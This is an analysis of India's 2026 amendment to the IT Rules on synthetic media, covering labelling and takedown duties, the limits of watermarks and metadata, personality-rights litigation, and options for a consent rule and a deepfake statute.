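Until Parliament passes an AI law, India's main controls on deepfakes are in the amendment to the IT Rules that MeitY published on 10 February 2026. Platforms must block some realistic AI-made media, label the rest, and remove unlawful material within hours of an order. They now remove a great deal, probably including some that should have stayed up. The labels are less reliable because the technology behind them is easy to defeat.

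The amendment took effect on 20 February, giving companies ten days to comply. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) thought this could be difficult in practice. On 26 February, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that had cited the code of criminal procedure without the criminal code.

### What counts as synthetic

The labelling duties apply to "synthetically generated information" (SGI). According to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026), SGI is audio, visual or audiovisual material that someone has artificially created or altered using a computer. It must also appear authentic and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

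A cloned voice meets this test, as does a realistic image of someone at a rally that never took place. A cartoon tiger does not, because nobody would mistake it for a real one. Text alone is never SGI, so a chatbot's false report of a bank collapse needs no label, although it may be unlawful for other reasons.

The definition also leaves out three kinds of ordinary work:

- Routine editing in good faith, such as reducing noise or correcting colours, if it does not materially change the meaning.
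- Documents, presentations, and teaching or research material prepared in good faith, unless the result is a false document or record.
- Changes that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, such as subtitles.

MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, adds that blurring a face or number plate to protect someone's privacy is not SGI. The answers help companies guess how the ministry will read the rules, but they have no legal force.

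The difficult cases fall between routine edits, such as adjusting brightness, and clear deception, such as forging a confession. For example, some phones can replace a person's closed eyes in a group photograph with open eyes from another shot. The result shows a moment that never quite happened, but few people would call it deceptive. Satire is harder to classify. An obvious parody probably falls outside the definition, but Nishith Desai Associates expect disputes over satire, re-enactments and embellished footage, because viewers differ in what they take to be real. A platform that is unsure has a reason to label too much, and people may stop noticing labels if they appear on every retouched photograph.

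### What services must block and what they must label

A service that lets people create or share SGI must take "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to stop them from producing or spreading unlawful material. The amendment lists four kinds: sexual or privacy-invading content, including child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent; false documents; material about making or obtaining explosives and weapons; and deceptive depictions of real people or events.

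Other SGI may circulate but must carry a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. It must also contain permanent metadata or another technical marker that identifies the tool used to make it. JSA (2026), another law firm, notes that this marker is required only "to the extent technically feasible". The service may not offer users a way to remove the label or marker, so a video editor cannot have a button for exporting a clip without metadata.

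Labels are therefore meant mainly for harmless or ambiguous material. A platform cannot make an unlawful sexual deepfake acceptable by labelling it. The law is less clear about a labelled video of a politician giving a speech he never gave. The ban applies to depictions likely to deceive, and a large enough label might prevent deception. But the label would not show that the politician had agreed to the use of his face, so the government is also considering a consent rule.

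Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have further duties. Before a post goes live, they must ask the user whether it is SGI, check the answer by technical means and add a label if it is. The government suggests a form as simple as "AI-generated: Yes/No". A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled or prohibited SGI has failed in its due diligence and risks losing its safe harbour. The amendment does not define "knowingly", so it is unclear what happens to a platform whose software misses a fake.

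### What changed from the drafts

MeitY's October 2025 draft was stricter in some respects. It would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the image, which on a vertical phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels is a full-width strip 192 pixels high. The final version requires only that the label be prominent, which leaves the design to the platform. Its definition also no longer covers text.

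Not all critics of the draft opposed labels. WITNESS (2025), an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights, said in its comments that it appreciated the government's aim of transparency.

The final amendment is broader than the draft in one respect, because it covers services that only carry synthetic media and not just those that help people create or alter it. Nishith Desai Associates think the amendment could extend to messaging apps and cloud storage. An app with end-to-end encryption would probably struggle to comply in full, since the company cannot see the videos its users send.

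In April 2026 MeitY again proposed a stricter label. The current rule requires "prominent visibility in the visual display". The replacement would require a "continuous and clearly visible display" for as long as the content lasts (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). ThePrint pointed out that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. The change is sensible for short videos, because people often start watching them halfway through or cut them into pieces.

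MeitY took comments until 7 May, but there is no sign that it has finalised the continuous label. In August a government official said that MeitY might separately adopt the duty to follow its advisories, which is part of the same package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Until MeitY adopts the April text, the February prominence standard applies.

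### One video and its deadlines

Suppose Vikram, a former employee of Asha's restaurant in Pune, wants to ruin her. He uses an online video generator to make a clip in which she appears to admit to serving spoiled meat.

| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Vikram asks for the clip | The generator must use reasonable measures to block deceptive depictions |
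| 9:05 | Its filter does not recognise Asha, and it makes the clip | It must add a visible label and, where feasible, embedded metadata |
| 9:20 | He crops out the label, records his screen and uploads the recording, answering "No" to the question about AI | A large platform must check his answer before the clip goes live |
| 10:00 | The check finds nothing. Asha sees the clip and complains of impersonation | The platform has two hours, until 12:00 |
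| Tuesday, 11:00 | The platform has not acted, and a senior police officer sends it a notice | The platform has three hours, until 14:00 |

The early steps are the weakest. Because Asha is not famous, the generator cannot easily detect that the woman in Vikram's photographs is a real person who never spoke those words. The platform then has only Vikram's answer and the result of running its detection software on a screen recording.

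The two-hour limit, which used to be 24 hours, applies to complaints about nudity, sexual content and impersonation, including morphed images. Although Asha's complaint is not an order, answering it on time is part of the due diligence that section 79 requires, so ignoring her puts the platform's safe harbour at risk.

The three-hour limit, formerly 36 hours, starts when the platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. A police notice must come from an officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher. The 11:00 notice and 14:00 deadline in the table are the ministry's example.

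The deadline depends on how the platform classifies the complaint. It has 36 hours, until 22:00 on Tuesday, if it treats Asha's message as a request to remove other prohibited content, but seven days if it treats it as a general grievance. By then the restaurant may have lost most of its customers. Each copy on another platform needs its own complaint or order, with a new deadline.

### Is the three-hour limit in force?

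The three-hour limit has been law since 20 February 2026, although The New Indian Express called it a proposal on 6 August.

The official statement that day dated the changes to 10 February, according to the Press Trust of India report in ThePrint, *Govt slashes online content takedown time to 2 hours for sensitive matters* (2026). The gazette notification has the same date, and its deadlines match the supposedly proposed ones. Even The New Indian Express article included a social media post from the news agency ANI, credited to the ministry, stating that the rules "have mandated" labels and that the deadline "has been reduced".

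The mistake spread to The Pioneer, where on 7 August *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described what would happen "if these changes take effect", although it also mentioned the February amendment. The spring draft, which really was a proposal, may have caused the confusion.

### How the marks work and how they disappear

Platforms have two main ways to recognise AI-made media without relying on the user's word: metadata and watermarks.

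Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. Content Credentials, based on an open standard called C2PA, is the best-known system for recording the origin of media. When a generator creates an image, it writes a record of which tool made the image and when. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Another program can check the signature and recalculate the hash, which will not match if someone has changed even one pixel.

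Signing metadata gives good protection against forgery but almost no protection against deletion. A screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata. Many platforms also discard metadata when they compress an upload, partly to save space and partly because it can reveal where someone took a photograph. Ordinary file formats cannot provide what the amendment calls "permanent metadata". Missing metadata also doesn't show whether an image is real, since most genuine photographs have no signed record either.

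A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. A simple version makes about half the pixels in an image slightly brighter and the rest slightly darker, in a pattern that looks random but is determined by a secret key. Nobody can see a change of one level on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A detector with the key adds up the brightness of the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts the brightness of those that should be darker. In an image without the watermark, the result should be close to zero, apart from chance variation.

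Suppose an image has a million pixels whose brightness typically varies by about 50 levels. The watermark adds a signal of 1,000,000 to the total, while chance variation adds noise of about 50 times the square root of a million, or 50,000. The signal is 20 times the noise, which is unmistakable. If someone crops the image to a hundredth of its area, the signal falls to 10,000 and the noise to 5,000. The signal is then only twice the noise, and the detector will be wrong about one time in six. Modern watermarks use neural networks to hide and find the pattern. They survive much more damage but rely on the same kind of repetition.

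An attacker can also have a second AI model redraw the image, keeping the scene while replacing the fine detail that holds the pattern. People who run an open model on their own computers may be able to turn off watermarking. Platforms also can't read a watermark unless the company that made it shares its detector. The amendment does not require companies to use a common standard, so a company could comply by using a watermark that no Indian platform can read.

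If there is no mark, platforms must rely on software that looks for visual or acoustic signs of AI generation. IANS lists government-backed projects including Saakshya, a detection system from the technology institutes in Jodhpur and Madras, and a project in Kharagpur to detect cloned voices during a call. Such tools will always miss some AI-generated content and wrongly flag some genuine content, and a new generator can suddenly make an old detector less accurate.

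### How well do labels perform?

Platforms did badly in two tests in 2025. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave any indication that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

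These tests took place before the Indian duties began, when labels were largely voluntary. Platforms may do better now that the law requires labels. But the Post's video had its credentials intact and Indicator openly used AI tools, whereas someone like Vikram would remove the marks first. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well labels work against people who intend to deceive.

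Watermarks have also done poorly against determined attackers. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that removes image watermarks and requires no knowledge of how they work or access to the detector. The attack reduced the best detection rate to 43% for the most resistant kind, which changes the structure of the image rather than only its fine detail. Few people who forward a misleading video would go to this trouble, but a fraud gang might, and someone would only need to write the software once.

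Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found a more worrying result in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments with 673 participants in total, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral offence. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they had believed the warning. How the researchers framed the task may partly explain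 this.

So a perfect label would have helped Asha but would not have saved her reputation. Some deepfakes also cause harm without deceiving anyone. A woman whose classmates circulate a sexual deepfake of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. For such material, the two-hour removal limit matters much more than any label.

### Too fast, too vague and too secret?

Critics objected to the deadlines from the start. On the day the amendment took effect, Bordoloi (2026) asked in *The 3-Hour Countdown* whether it would be a masterstroke for safety or the "death knell for digital freedom". The practical objection is that three hours is too short to judge a difficult case. A moderator may have to decide at night whether a video in Marathi is defamation or fair criticism, without hearing from the person who posted it. Platforms will respond by automating removal with software that is bad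 at recognising satire.

Singh reports that officials replied that 36 hours was useless once something had gone viral. This is true, and it is a strong argument for fast removal of intimate images, where a mistaken removal does little harm compared with a delay. The argument is weaker for political speech, because a satirical video about a vote in Parliament may be worthless if the platform restores it a week later.

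Platforms also have little reason to resist. According to The News Minute's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, a Meta employee who spoke anonymously to the news site Newslaundry said "we have to comply" with notices under section 79 because the company would otherwise lose its safe harbour. Platforms face no matching penalty for removing lawful material, and the amendment makes deletion still safer by confirming that they keep their protection when they remove material under the rules, even with automated tools.

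Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India from January to June 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months and 28,000 in the first half of 2025. Indonesia was the only country with more restrictions.

The three-hour limit is not the only possible cause of the increase. The figure covers all kinds of content, most of which may have nothing to do with AI, and the period included large protests by young people in May. The figure also does not show how many restrictions were mistakes. The government's information bureau says that most removals in the last two years targeted financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. The digital rights group SFLC.in found that most of the material removed after the May protests was political. Both claims could be right, since they describe different periods and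 may count different things.

Two cases in which nobody alleged a deepfake give the critics some support. In late November or early December, the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted satire about a party's position on the bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies. Within hours he was notified that X had restricted the post after a request from MeitY. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi whose video discussed seats reserved for women, was not told where the order came from.

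The ministry's conduct during protests in October added to the suspicion. While demonstrators were demanding the Chief Election Commissioner's resignation, MeitY urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It also recommended labels and added context, which are milder than removal, and reminded platforms that their actions had to comply with the IT Act. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) described the treatment of protesters' posts as a crackdown on dissent. A power to remove deceptive videos within three hours is useful in a riot, when a fake can get people killed, but a government could also use it to suppress criticism.

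The government points to several safeguards. Since 15 November 2025, only senior officials have been able to issue removal notices under section 79, and they must give reasons. The website Digital India says the aim is for removal to be "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Users can complain to the platform and then to a government appellate forum. But it is difficult to appeal without knowing what the order said or who issued it, and even a successful appeal comes only after the content has been removed.

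### What the courts have decided

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two ways the government can have posts removed. Section 69A of the IT Act lets the government order a platform to block content on a limited list of grounds, such as national security and public order. Under section 79, an official notifies the platform that content is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its safe harbour if it leaves the content up. Many of these notices go through Sahyog, a portal set up by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre.

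The social media company X challenged the second method in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. It argued that section 79 only describes when a platform loses its protection, and that the government was using it as a blocking power without the safeguards of section 69A. On 24 September 2025 the court rejected the petition. It upheld Sahyog and ruled that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. X appealed.

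The judgment was a clear win for the government, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the February amendment. Platforms still had 36 hours to remove content when the court ruled. An Indian citizen who challenged the removal of her own video also would not face the nationality problem that X faced as a foreign company.

The government did less well in the Punjab and Haryana High Court. In August 2026 the police superintendent of Yamuna Nagar had Facebook disable the page of Haryana 24 News Network, saying a company director was using it to intimidate the victim in an extortion case. According to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*, the judge called this "sheer highhandedness" and set the order aside on 5 October because the superintendent's rank was too low to issue it.

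More importantly, the court held that when officials send a notice to the platform, they must also give the user a copy. The IT Rules do not mention this duty, but the judge read it into the rules as an essential part of natural justice. The ruling gives users a notice they can appeal against, but not a hearing before removal.

On 2 December MeitY asked platforms to share removal notices with the users affected, along with details of the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This is an improvement if platforms follow it. But it is an advisory, and it asks platforms to do what the court had told officials to do. It also leaves out orders under section 69A, so a ministry could use that section to keep a removal quiet when the section's grounds apply.

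Other cases have raised the same issue, including one that the news site Molitics brought in the Delhi High Court after its Facebook page became unavailable throughout India on 29 March 2026, according to *Can State Take Down Your Post Without Hearing?* (Unnikrishnan, 2026). None of the rulings described here decides whether three hours is long enough or whether the labelling duties are valid. A separate argument, that the rules go further than the IT Act allows, is relevant to the case for a new statute.

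### China and the European Union

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Its rules cover text as well as images, audio and video, and require both visible labels and hidden ones in the metadata. They also deal with uncertainty better than India's, because the labels give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is. A platform marks content as AI-generated if it finds a hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if it finds none but the user declares that AI made it, and as suspected AI-generated content if there are only other signs of AI. India's rules offer only a label or no label, although platforms will often be unsure whether AI made something.

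The European Union divides the duties differently. Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, though for evidently artistic or satirical work they can do so in a way that does not spoil it. People who make deepfakes for purely private purposes have no duty to disclose them. Article 50 sets no deadline for removing content because other laws deal with unlawful material. India puts most of the burden on platforms, which are easier to find than millions of users but know less about how any particular video was made.

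### What a statute could add

An Act could place duties directly on companies that build AI generators, whether or not they count as intermediaries. It could require them to use a common watermark standard and give platforms free access to the detectors. Platforms would then catch many ordinary fakes that now arrive from other companies' generators without anyone checking the watermark, though an expert with an open model could still evade detection.

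The law could also replace an all-or-nothing penalty with fines proportionate to the failure. Losing safe harbour for one post may cost a platform nothing or a great deal, depending on whether someone sues. A regulator that can fine platforms could judge their overall performance. Each month it might upload 1,000 marked videos to a platform, count how many are labelled and publish the result. It could do the same with genuine videos, so that platforms could not improve their scores by labelling everything.

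Parliament could set different deadlines for different harms. A two-hour deadline makes sense for an intimate image. For a disputed political video, a platform could add a warning and limit recommendations while someone reviews it, then remove it only if the official's reasons are sound. The Act could guarantee users a copy of every notice, with narrow exceptions for cases such as an active police investigation. It could also set a deadline for platforms to restore material they removed by mistake.

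MeitY could make some of these changes, particularly those on notices and deadlines, by amending the IT Rules again. But a later ministry could reverse them the same way. The protections for users most need an Act, because the government that would have to respect them also sends the notices.

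## What would a consent rule for a person's face and voice change?

A consent rule would have the least effect on the most harmful deepfakes, such as sexual fakes, investment frauds and forged confessions. These are mostly illegal already, and the people who make them would not ask for permission. The rule would have more effect on advertisers, film studios, political parties and app companies, which generally try to obey the law. They now run little risk in copying an ordinary person's face or voice if they label the result.

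A label shows that a clip is synthetic, but not whether the person in it agreed. Viewers may assume that she did. Some singers and actors license digital copies of their voices, so a listener who hears a famous voice with an AI label could reasonably think someone had paid to use it.

### A labelled advertisement

Asha, the restaurant owner in Pune, posts cooking videos on an open profile. Without asking her, a spice company could copy the audio, clone her voice with an online tool and use it in an advertisement to recommend a brand of chilli powder. The advertisement could open with the words "this voice is AI-generated" and carry the required metadata.

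The tool and the platform have probably met their duties under the IT Rules, since the spoken disclosure makes it hard to call the advertisement deceptive. Asha can't easily sue for defamation, because praising chilli powder does not damage her reputation. Copyright doesn't help her either, because nobody owns copyright in a voice. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists consumer law among the laws that may apply to deepfakes and impersonation. The consumer protection authority could fine the company for a misleading endorsement, but Asha would not receive the money.

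Asha's best argument comes from *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994), in which the Supreme Court gave the use of a person's "name or likeness" without consent, in advertising or otherwise, as an example of a violation of privacy. The judges did not mention voices, but a court could extend the principle to them without much difficulty. India has therefore had a consent rule of sorts since 1994, but Asha would have to bring a civil suit to use it. If a fair fee for her voice was 20,000 rupees and a lawyer charged 200,000, she would be unwise to sue.

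Under a consent rule, Asha would only have to show that the voice was recognisably hers, not that she was famous, that she had lost income or that anyone had been fooled. The company would then have to produce her agreement, which it could not do. But she would still face the lawyer's bill unless the Act also gave her a cheap way to complain and a fixed minimum payment.

### What celebrities have won in court

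Celebrities already have something close to a consent rule. Indian judges have developed "personality rights", which let people control the commercial use of their name, face, voice and other recognisable traits. No statute defines these rights, and judges have based them on privacy, copyright and the law against passing off, which stops traders from falsely suggesting that someone endorses their goods.

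The Delhi High Court granted the actor Anil Kapoor one of the broadest orders of this kind in *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023). Kapoor, represented by fourteen lawyers, complained about ringtones, key chains, fake bookings for motivational speeches, pornographic fakes and AI images that put his face on actresses' bodies. The judge barred sixteen defendants from misusing his name, image or voice with AI and other tools, and ordered 44 links removed and three web addresses suspended. She issued the order at the first hearing, without waiting for the defendants' written replies.

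The order restrains misuse "either for monetary gains or otherwise", but then refers to videos made "for commercial purposes", so it is unclear whether it covers a fan's free video.

In a case closer to Asha's, the singer Arijit Singh sued companies whose AI tools let users convert recordings into his voice. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted him interim protection and took the view that offering such a tool without his permission violated his rights. Asha could cite that decision, although the judge relied heavily on Singh's fame.

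Delhi judges have since become more careful. Alakh Pandey, founder of the tutoring company Physics Wallah, sued over a large collection of online material. On 4 August 2026 the judge told him to sort the alleged violations by defendant and by type, according to *The Road Not Taken (Down)* (2026), an analysis on the intellectual property blog SpicyIP. The next day the judge warned that personality rights as Pandey claimed them "may be over broad". Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Personality Rights Can't Extinguish Caricature, Lampooning Or Parody* that the judge protected Pandey only against sexually vulgar content, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation.

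Judges make these interim orders on a preliminary view of the case, and the orders don't always last. The YouTuber Bhuvan Bam obtained one in January 2026 but had to file another application by April, according to LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Content* (2026).

### The Gadkari order

Even a government minister may need weeks to get deepfakes removed. In late July 2026, Nitin Gadkari sued Meta, X, Google and unknown users in the Bombay High Court over AI-generated videos and posts containing allegations that he and his family had profited from E20, the government's programme for blending ethanol into petrol. He asked for 11 crore (110 million) rupees in damages, according to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC Orders Takedown of AI Deepfakes Targeting Gadkari* (2026).

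The court postponed the first hearing because Google had not received the papers (Mahajani, 2026, *Bombay HC Adjourns Nitin Gadkari’s Plea Seeking Removal Of Alleged Deepfake Content*). On 5 August it ordered the platforms to remove the material and disclose details of the uploaders (Open Magazine, 2026, *Bombay HC Orders Meta, X to Remove Alleged Deepfake Posts*). Four weeks later the judge had to order X to comply and order the removal of new content (Benwal, 2026, *Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes*).

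Consent had little to do with the outcome. *Bombay High Court orders takedown of deepfakes, AI images* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the judge called the material "absolutely vile and abusive" and that Meta and Google had agreed to remove it. When Meta's lawyer said that some of the content might be fair, Gadkari's lawyer replied that he was not trying to stop fair criticism. A consent rule without exceptions could have gone much further and might have covered a harmless AI cartoon of the minister filling his car with sugar cane, as long as his face was recognisable.

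The judge also let Gadkari report future deepfakes directly to the platforms and return to court in a "grey area". But on the same day in Delhi, the judge in Pandey's case said that internet providers and domain registrars must remain neutral and can't have discretion to block websites merely because a party asks, Thapliyal reported. He let them check only whether a site was a copy of one he had already blocked. A social network is a different kind of company, but Parliament would face the same choice about who judges doubtful cases.

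### Criminal law and people without lawyers

The criminal law costs victims less to use, but most of it predates generative AI. Section 66E of the IT Act punishes publishing an image of someone's "private area" without consent, with up to three years in prison. It fits a secretly taken photograph better than a sexual deepfake, because a defence lawyer can argue that the body in the fake isn't the victim's. Section 67A avoids this problem by punishing the online publication of sexually explicit material whether or not anyone consented, with up to five years for a first offence. Section 66D covers cheating by impersonating someone online, such as cloning a son's voice to ask his mother for money. The criminal code also covers defamation and forgery intended to harm a reputation.

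None of these offences fits the chilli powder advertisement well, since it is neither sexual nor insulting and the company disclosed its use of AI.

Police do not always act on the offences that do apply. According to Nadkarni, on 2 July 2026 the Madras High Court told the Tamil Nadu police to promptly investigate the morphing and circulation of images of an Indian woman living in Singapore. The court treated such conduct as a violation of her constitutional right to bodily privacy and dignity.

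| Remedy | Who can realistically use it | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | Anyone | Two hours for intimate images or impersonation, if the platform agrees that the complaint qualifies | Removal of that copy |
| Police complaint | Anyone, if there may be a crime | Unpredictable, and a trial can take years | Investigation and possibly punishment |
| Civil suit | Anyone in principle, mostly celebrities in practice | Days or weeks for an interim order | Removal, uploaders' details and possibly damages |

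### Photographs and recordings already in public

India's data protection law, the DPDP Act, excludes data that people have made public themselves. This leaves a large gap, even though the Act seems the natural place for a consent rule. Section 3 gives the example of someone who shares personal data on social media while blogging her views, which is close to what Asha does with her cooking videos.

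The exclusion depends on who published the material. If a cousin posts a photograph of Asha at a wedding, Asha has not made it public herself, so a company that copies it can't claim the exclusion on that basis. The same applies to a leaked recording of a phone call. A company that collects a million photographs from the internet will rarely know who first uploaded each one.

The gap matters more for faces and voices than for most personal data. Asha can change her phone number if she regrets publishing it, but she can't change her voice. Current tools can imitate a voice from a few seconds of clear speech, and almost anyone who has posted a video has published that much.

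Even under the present wording, she could argue that a clip in which her cloned voice recommends chilli powder is new personal data about her, which she never made public. She published only recordings of what she actually said. Nobody knows whether the Data Protection Board would accept this argument. Even if it did, the Act provides for fines paid to the government and not for compensation.

Copyright offers limited help to the person in a photograph, because the photographer usually owns the rights. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its case against OpenAI, according to Nadkarni. It took the preliminary view that storing ANI's written work to train AI models was fair dealing. The decision was about text, but similar reasoning may make it harder for someone to stop a company from training on her videos.

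Parliament could keep the exclusion, which lets companies copy and analyse public material, but require consent before they publish a realistic imitation of an identifiable person. This would protect Asha from the advertisement but still let a company train AI on her videos along with millions of others, which probably does her much less harm. If the government wants consent for training as well, it will have to narrow the exclusion, and developers will object much more strongly.

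### Models from Parliament, Denmark and the United States

Shrikant Shinde, a member of Parliament from the Shiv Sena party, has already proposed a consent rule in the Regulation of Deepfake Bill, which he introduced in the Lok Sabha on 5 December 2025. The bill would require prior consent from the people depicted, punish malicious deepfakes and create a deepfake task force. It is a private member's bill, meaning the government did not sponsor it, and Parliament last passed one of those in 1970. India still had no dedicated deepfake statute in August 2026, according to Nadkarni. Three other private members' bills, on children's online safety, were listed for that summer's session and were not expected to progress either. Shinde's bill is unlikely to become law, but MeitY could still draw ideas from it.

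Denmark's government proposed a much broader right in 2025. Its draft amendment to the copyright law would let anyone object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of people in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm others. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. Lawmakers may have changed these terms since the 2025 draft.

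The United States chose a narrower law. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. India already sets a two-hour limit, so it has little to learn from the American deadline. The American offence is more useful to India because it clearly covers images that put a real face on a fake body, which section 66E of India's IT Act may not cover.

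The narrow approach also avoids most of the conflict with free speech, because criticism of politicians rarely depends on sexual deepfakes. But it would not help Asha in the chilli powder case. A sensible Indian law might therefore borrow from both countries, combining a firm ban on intimate fakes with a separate consent rule that covers advertisements and other realistic imitations and allows exceptions.

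### What would count as consent?

Someone who agrees to appear in one advertisement has not agreed to endorse a political party. Anantam IAS suggests that consent should be specific, informed, limited to a purpose and revocable, and that the law could require separate permission for capturing, cloning, training, generating and distributing. Five permissions seem too many, because people would click through them without reading. Requiring a record that names who may use the likeness, for what and for how long would be simpler. A line in an app's terms of service allowing "any use in any media" should not count as consent.

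The law would also have to define an imitation. Kapoor's lawyers relied on a 1988 American case in which the singer Bette Midler sued the carmaker Ford over a commercial that used a human sound-alike. A rule that covered only AI imitations would let the spice company hire a mimic instead, while a rule that covered all imitations would threaten the livelihoods of stage mimics, who have a large following in India. The rule could apply to human imitators only when an advertisement implies that the real person endorses the product.

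Under the DPDP Act, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but earlier uses remain lawful. This rule would work for an advertisement, which the company could stop running. It would work badly for a film, because an actor could demand more money the week before release by threatening to withdraw. Parliament could let people withdraw from future uses but not from a finished work they had agreed to. When someone withdraws consent for their voice, a company can delete a separate file that models only that voice, but it can't easily remove the voice from a large model trained on thousands of speakers.

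The DPDP Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and generally requires a parent's verifiable consent. This protects children less well when the parents run the family's video channel and keep the income. For commercial uses, the law could also require an older child's agreement and let her cancel the permission when she turns 18. Existing claims offer little guidance for ordinary families. According to SpicyIP, the plaintiffs in a recent case involving Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of two film stars, argued that a family name carries a reputation much as a trademark does.

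**Rights after death.** In 2023 the Delhi High Court held that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's privacy and publicity rights had ended with his death, and rejected his father's request to stop a film about him. Some artists ask the family anyway. The composer A. R. Rahman said he had obtained permission from the families of two dead singers, and paid the families, when he recreated the singers' voices for a song released in 2024. Denmark's 50 years of protection after death would give heirs a long time to obstruct historians and film-makers. A shorter period, limited to advertising and sexual content, would prevent the worst abuses.

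News organisations would need an exception so that they could show a deepfake while exposing it, and researchers who build detection tools would need one too. An exception for art is harder to define. A novelist can invent a conversation between Gandhi and Churchill, and a film-maker should be able to do the same with AI if the audience understands that it is fiction. But an exception for anything its maker calls art would be too wide, because an advertising agency could avoid the consent rule by calling its advertisements short films.

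### Could politicians use the rule against their critics?

A rule that depended only on consent could let politicians block satire that imitates them, because people rarely agree to be ridiculed. The politician Raghav Chadha sued over AI-generated videos and images that copied his face and voice and portrayed his political decisions negatively. The Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five or six explicit and vulgar posts (accounts differ) but refused a blanket ban on political satire, according to RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown of Six Vulgar AI Posts* (2026). Under a consent rule without exceptions, he could have won against every post that realistically imitated him, because he had agreed to none of them.

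Even without such a rule, judges have not always protected satire. In a case brought by a plaintiff named Balkrishna, Meta's lawyer argued that some of the disputed links were "pure parody or at best lampooning". The court dealt with that argument in one sentence, according to SpicyIP's *A Course Correction That Wasn’t* (2026). Other judges have been more careful. In a suit by the film-maker Karan Johar, the court left eight links alone after hearing arguments about parody, according to Supreme Today. The Delhi High Court (2025) told another group of plaintiffs to sue separately over parody, satire and criticism so that both sides could be heard. A satirist's protection currently depends too much on which judge hears the case.

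A written exception could improve on the *Kapoor* order, which protects satire and "genuine criticism" but withdraws the protection when speech "results in tarnishment". That is a poor test, since good satire usually tarnishes someone. A better test would be whether a reasonable viewer would take the clip for real. This would protect a comedian's video of a minister singing an apology to every motorist in India, but not a realistic clip of the same minister announcing a fictitious ban on petrol cars. If someone cut the label and the studio laughter from the comedian's video, that person should be liable, not the comedian.

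Parliament could also use another part of the *Rajagopal* judgment. The Supreme Court held that public officials can't sue for breach of privacy over their official conduct, even when a publication is false, unless the publisher showed reckless disregard for the truth. Parody would usually be safe under this test because it isn't meant to be believed. A person who fabricated a video of a minister taking a bribe would have no defence, because he would know it was false.

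Exceptions won't help much if platforms have to apply them in a hurry, since deleting a disputed clip is safer for them than leaving it up. For clips about ministers, legislators and candidates, the consent rule could require a court order before removal, except for sexual content and impersonation used for fraud. The judge should hear the person who posted the clip where possible, and a politician who sues over obvious satire should pay the other side's costs. Some damaging fakes would stay online longer because of this, which would be a real drawback in the last days of an election. But the February rules already provide for removing deceptive depictions within three hours of an order, so the consent rule doesn't need to provide for fast removal too.

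## How could a law limit AI agents in finance and public services?

A law on AI agents would probably work best if it limited particular actions, such as paying a stranger or refusing someone a pension, instead of setting a permitted level of autonomy. The RBI already controls payments in roughly this way, and its rules would stop many of the mistakes an agent could make with a customer's money. But they apply to banks and payment companies, not to everyone who builds an agent. They are also designed for payments that the customer starts herself or has scheduled in advance.

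According to Ease My Prep, the government was weighing how much autonomy agents should have and whether they may retain and reuse data. These issues need separate rules. An agent that needs permission for every payment could still keep a copy of the user's identity card for years. Deleting stored data would not prevent an agent from emptying the user's account if it can make payments without permission.

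### Why agents are a separate problem

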